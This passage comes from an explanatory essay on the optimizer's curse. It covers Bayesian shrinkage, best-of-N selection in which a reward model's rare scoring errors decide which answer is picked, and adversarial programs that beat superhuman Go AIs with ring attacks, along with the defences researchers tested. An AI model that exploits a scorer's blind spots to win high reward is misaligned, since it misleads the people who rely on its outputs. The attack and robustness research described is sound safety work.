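| 10 | 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
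| 1,000 | 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |

Each agent chooses better than the one above it, and the last is also less disappointed than the first. Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* also confirms that disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. Equally good options are therefore close to the worst case for an agent that becomes more accurate as it searches more widely.

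Overestimates do harm when an agent must decide whether to act at all. Suppose carrying out any of these plans uses up 3 units of value. With errors of standard deviation one, an agent that compares 10 plans will usually do nothing, because its best estimate averages 2.18. An agent that compares 1,000 will nearly always act, and will lose about 0.7 units on average.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler correct for this by combining each estimate with a prior, an expectation about how good such options generally are. If true values and errors vary equally, as in the first two rows of the second table, the agent should move every estimate halfway towards the average. The winner's estimate then falls from 4.58 to 2.29, its true value, so the agent declines to pay 3 for it.

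The agent doesn't need to know in advance how much the options differ. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can learn the prior from the options themselves. If the estimates have a variance of 2 and the errors are known to account for 1, the other 1 must come from real differences between the options.

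Shrinking estimates toward the average can also change which option looks best. Suppose the true values of some kind of plan average zero, with a standard deviation of 10. A well-tested plan has an estimate of 12 with a standard error of 5, while an untried one has an estimate of 20 with a standard error of 20. Shrinking lowers the first estimate to 9.6 and the second to 4. An agent that ignored the difference in reliability would choose the untried plan.

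Both calculations depend on the size of the errors, and *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that people usually know it. The paper surveyed research that used a model to estimate the benefits of a decision rule. Researchers often defended their estimates by pointing out that the model was accurate or well calibrated, or that they had trained it on separate data. None of these checks rules out false gains, even when the data come from a randomised trial. Two models trained on different halves of the data can share the same misspecification, so the second may confirm the first one's mistake.

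It is safer to test the chosen option on real outcomes that were not used in the search. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) takes this approach, and notes that methods that only correct the estimate do not supply a better plan if the search has settled on a poor one.

### When a high score is mostly error

Errors that follow a bell curve are a mild case, because very large ones are extremely rare. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens when large errors are more common. It studies best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model, a program trained to score answers, picks the one with the highest score. With 64 answers, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time. A fault confined to that 1% can therefore determine which answer is picked while barely affecting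 the reward model's average accuracy.

Whether wider search helps depends on how the scoring errors are distributed. If errors follow a bell curve and are equally large for good and bad answers, an extremely high score is evidence of a very good answer, and wider search keeps helping. If huge errors are common enough, an extremely high score is mostly evidence of a huge error. As the search widens, the chosen answer's quality then rises at first but eventually falls back to that of an answer picked at random. When errors are largest for the worst answers, the choice can become worse than random even if the errors follow a bell curve.

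Gui and colleagues checked this on public data from 13 reward models and five kinds of task, 65 combinations in all. In 59 of them, the answers in the top eighth of scores were no worse than average. The six exceptions all involved programming. For three reward models, including the very large Nemotron-340B, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct one less often than picking at random, by 8 to 17 percentage points.

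This failure is uncommon, and an agent can avoid much of it by searching less. Gui and colleagues used half of the data to choose a limit on N and tested it on the other half. In the six bad cases, the limit raised the share of correct programs by about nine percentage points over always picking from 32. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes another remedy, pessimism, which lowers doubtful scores and does not require retraining the reward model.

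Neither remedy is complete. Gui and colleagues also proved that results from a limited number of answers cannot show that a wider search is safe, because the harmful scores may be too rare to have appeared. An agent that plans with a learned model of the world has the same problem. The plans that look best may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the agent has no record of how wrong the model is about them.

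### Rivals who learn the same patterns

A reward model's faults stay fixed while an agent searches, but traders who search a market for patterns change those patterns by acting on them. Suppose that a share reliably rises by 2% every Friday. Traders who notice will buy it on Thursday, which pushes up Thursday's price until little of the Friday rise remains. Their models, which correctly predicted the rise, become wrong once enough traders act on them.

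The economist Paul Samuelson argued in 1965 that price changes should be unpredictable in a market whose traders anticipate well. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz added in 1980 that competition cannot remove every predictable error, because research costs money. If prices already reflected everything, traders could not earn back the cost of the research that keeps prices accurate, and they would stop doing it.

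As AI makes research cheaper, traders should find and trade away price patterns that were once too small to be worth finding. A trader who improves more slowly than the competition will then find price changes harder to predict. Prices themselves will be better forecasts, which helps anyone who only wants to know what the market expects.

The founder whose AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi told Astral Codex Ten that he did not expect to repeat it. Another seven months of the same growth would make him more than $100 billion. He said that Kalshi had only so much easy money, that his AI had already taken it, and that people with similar AIs were starting to compete with him for it.

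His account illustrates the mechanism but is little help in measuring it. Kalshi is too small for such growth to have continued even without rivals. The optimizer's curse also applies to his bot. If many people run trading bots, the one with the best record has probably been lucky as well as good, and it will probably do worse next time.

### Superhuman programs that lost to weak opponents

Rivals can also search for an agent's mistakes directly. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, learned mostly by playing against itself and is far better than any human. In 2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reported that a program trained only to beat KataGo won more than 97% of their games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman. Training the attacking program took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

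The attacker was weak enough at Go that amateurs could beat it. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it before KataGo responded to the danger. Human experts learned to do the same, and the method also worked against several other superhuman programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

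- KataGo's developer had added positions based on the known attack to its training.
- The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds of training in which an attacker looked for new weaknesses and KataGo learned to defend against them.
- They trained a new program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the usual kind was to blame.

The first two defences worked well against the attacks they had trained on. The researchers then trained new attackers against each defended program. The table gives the results. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the safety organisation FAR.AI's account of the same research. Search is the number of steps the defended program took to examine each move.

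| Defended program | Attack | Search | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Same ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | New ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Same new attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| After nine rounds | Final-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
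| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, predicting that it would capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier position made that capture illegal. KataGo's input showed which moves the rule forbade, but KataGo had evidently not learned when the rule mattered.

Deeper search made some attacks much less successful. But human players saw the variations on the ring as minor and could easily defend against them, while the programs had to learn almost every one separately. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is responsible, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it.

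This weakness persisted despite KataGo's skill, not because of it, and ordinary opponents seldom exposed it. A rival's search made it damaging. That search resembles the optimizer's curse with the roles reversed, because training an attacker means trying many strategies and keeping those that lead to positions the defender overrates. Such an attacker needs many games against a fixed copy of the defender, and a defender that kept learning would be harder to exploit.

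Later work has made some progress. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes a network that adds transformer layers to the usual design to help it take in the whole board. It plays better than the usual design and handles ring-shaped groups better. KataGo's public training run switched to transformer networks in August 2026 because they were stronger and more efficient, but nobody seems to have published a test of new attackers against them. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator says that ring-shaped groups are among the problems Go programs still struggle with.

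### What would have to grow faster

A more capable agent can also correct these errors better. It can shrink its estimates more accurately, run more tests before it acts and look for its own weaknesses before a rival does. Whether error rises depends on how fast this correction improves compared with how fast the search widens or rivals get stronger.

If errors follow a bell curve, a capable agent's gains in accuracy should easily outweigh the effect of its wider search. In the first table, widening the search from 1,000 equally good options to a million raises the overestimate from 3.24s to 4.86s. Shrinking the agent's errors by a third would cancel that increase.

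Wider search does much more harm when the errors are rare blind spots. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 is worthless but, because of a flaw in the agent's model, looks better than every sound plan. An agent that compares 10 plans will choose a worthless one about 1% of the time. If its successor has a tenth as many blind spots but compares 1,000 plans, the risk rises to about 10%. To keep the risk constant, blind spots must become rarer as fast as the search widens.

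Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a similar condition for reward models that learn from comparisons between pairs of answers. In their analysis, the number of answers the agent searches can safely grow about as fast as the number of comparisons. Searching more widely brings no further gain and may make the results worse. They tested part of this by training smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons made by a large reward model instead of human judges. The best result each small model achieved rose with the amount of data roughly as predicted, though human judges might behave differently.

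This condition is easiest to meet where feedback is quick and automatic, as it is for programs and proofs. Where feedback takes years or needs human judgement, an agent can use computing power to widen its search much faster than it can collect evidence about its blind spots.

An agent's error rises if its rivals improve at predicting or exploiting it faster than it improves at doing the same to them. In the nine rounds of Go training, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them. That favours a defender who already knows the attack. But a defender who wants to be safe in advance has to find every attack first, because a rival needs only one that the defender missed.
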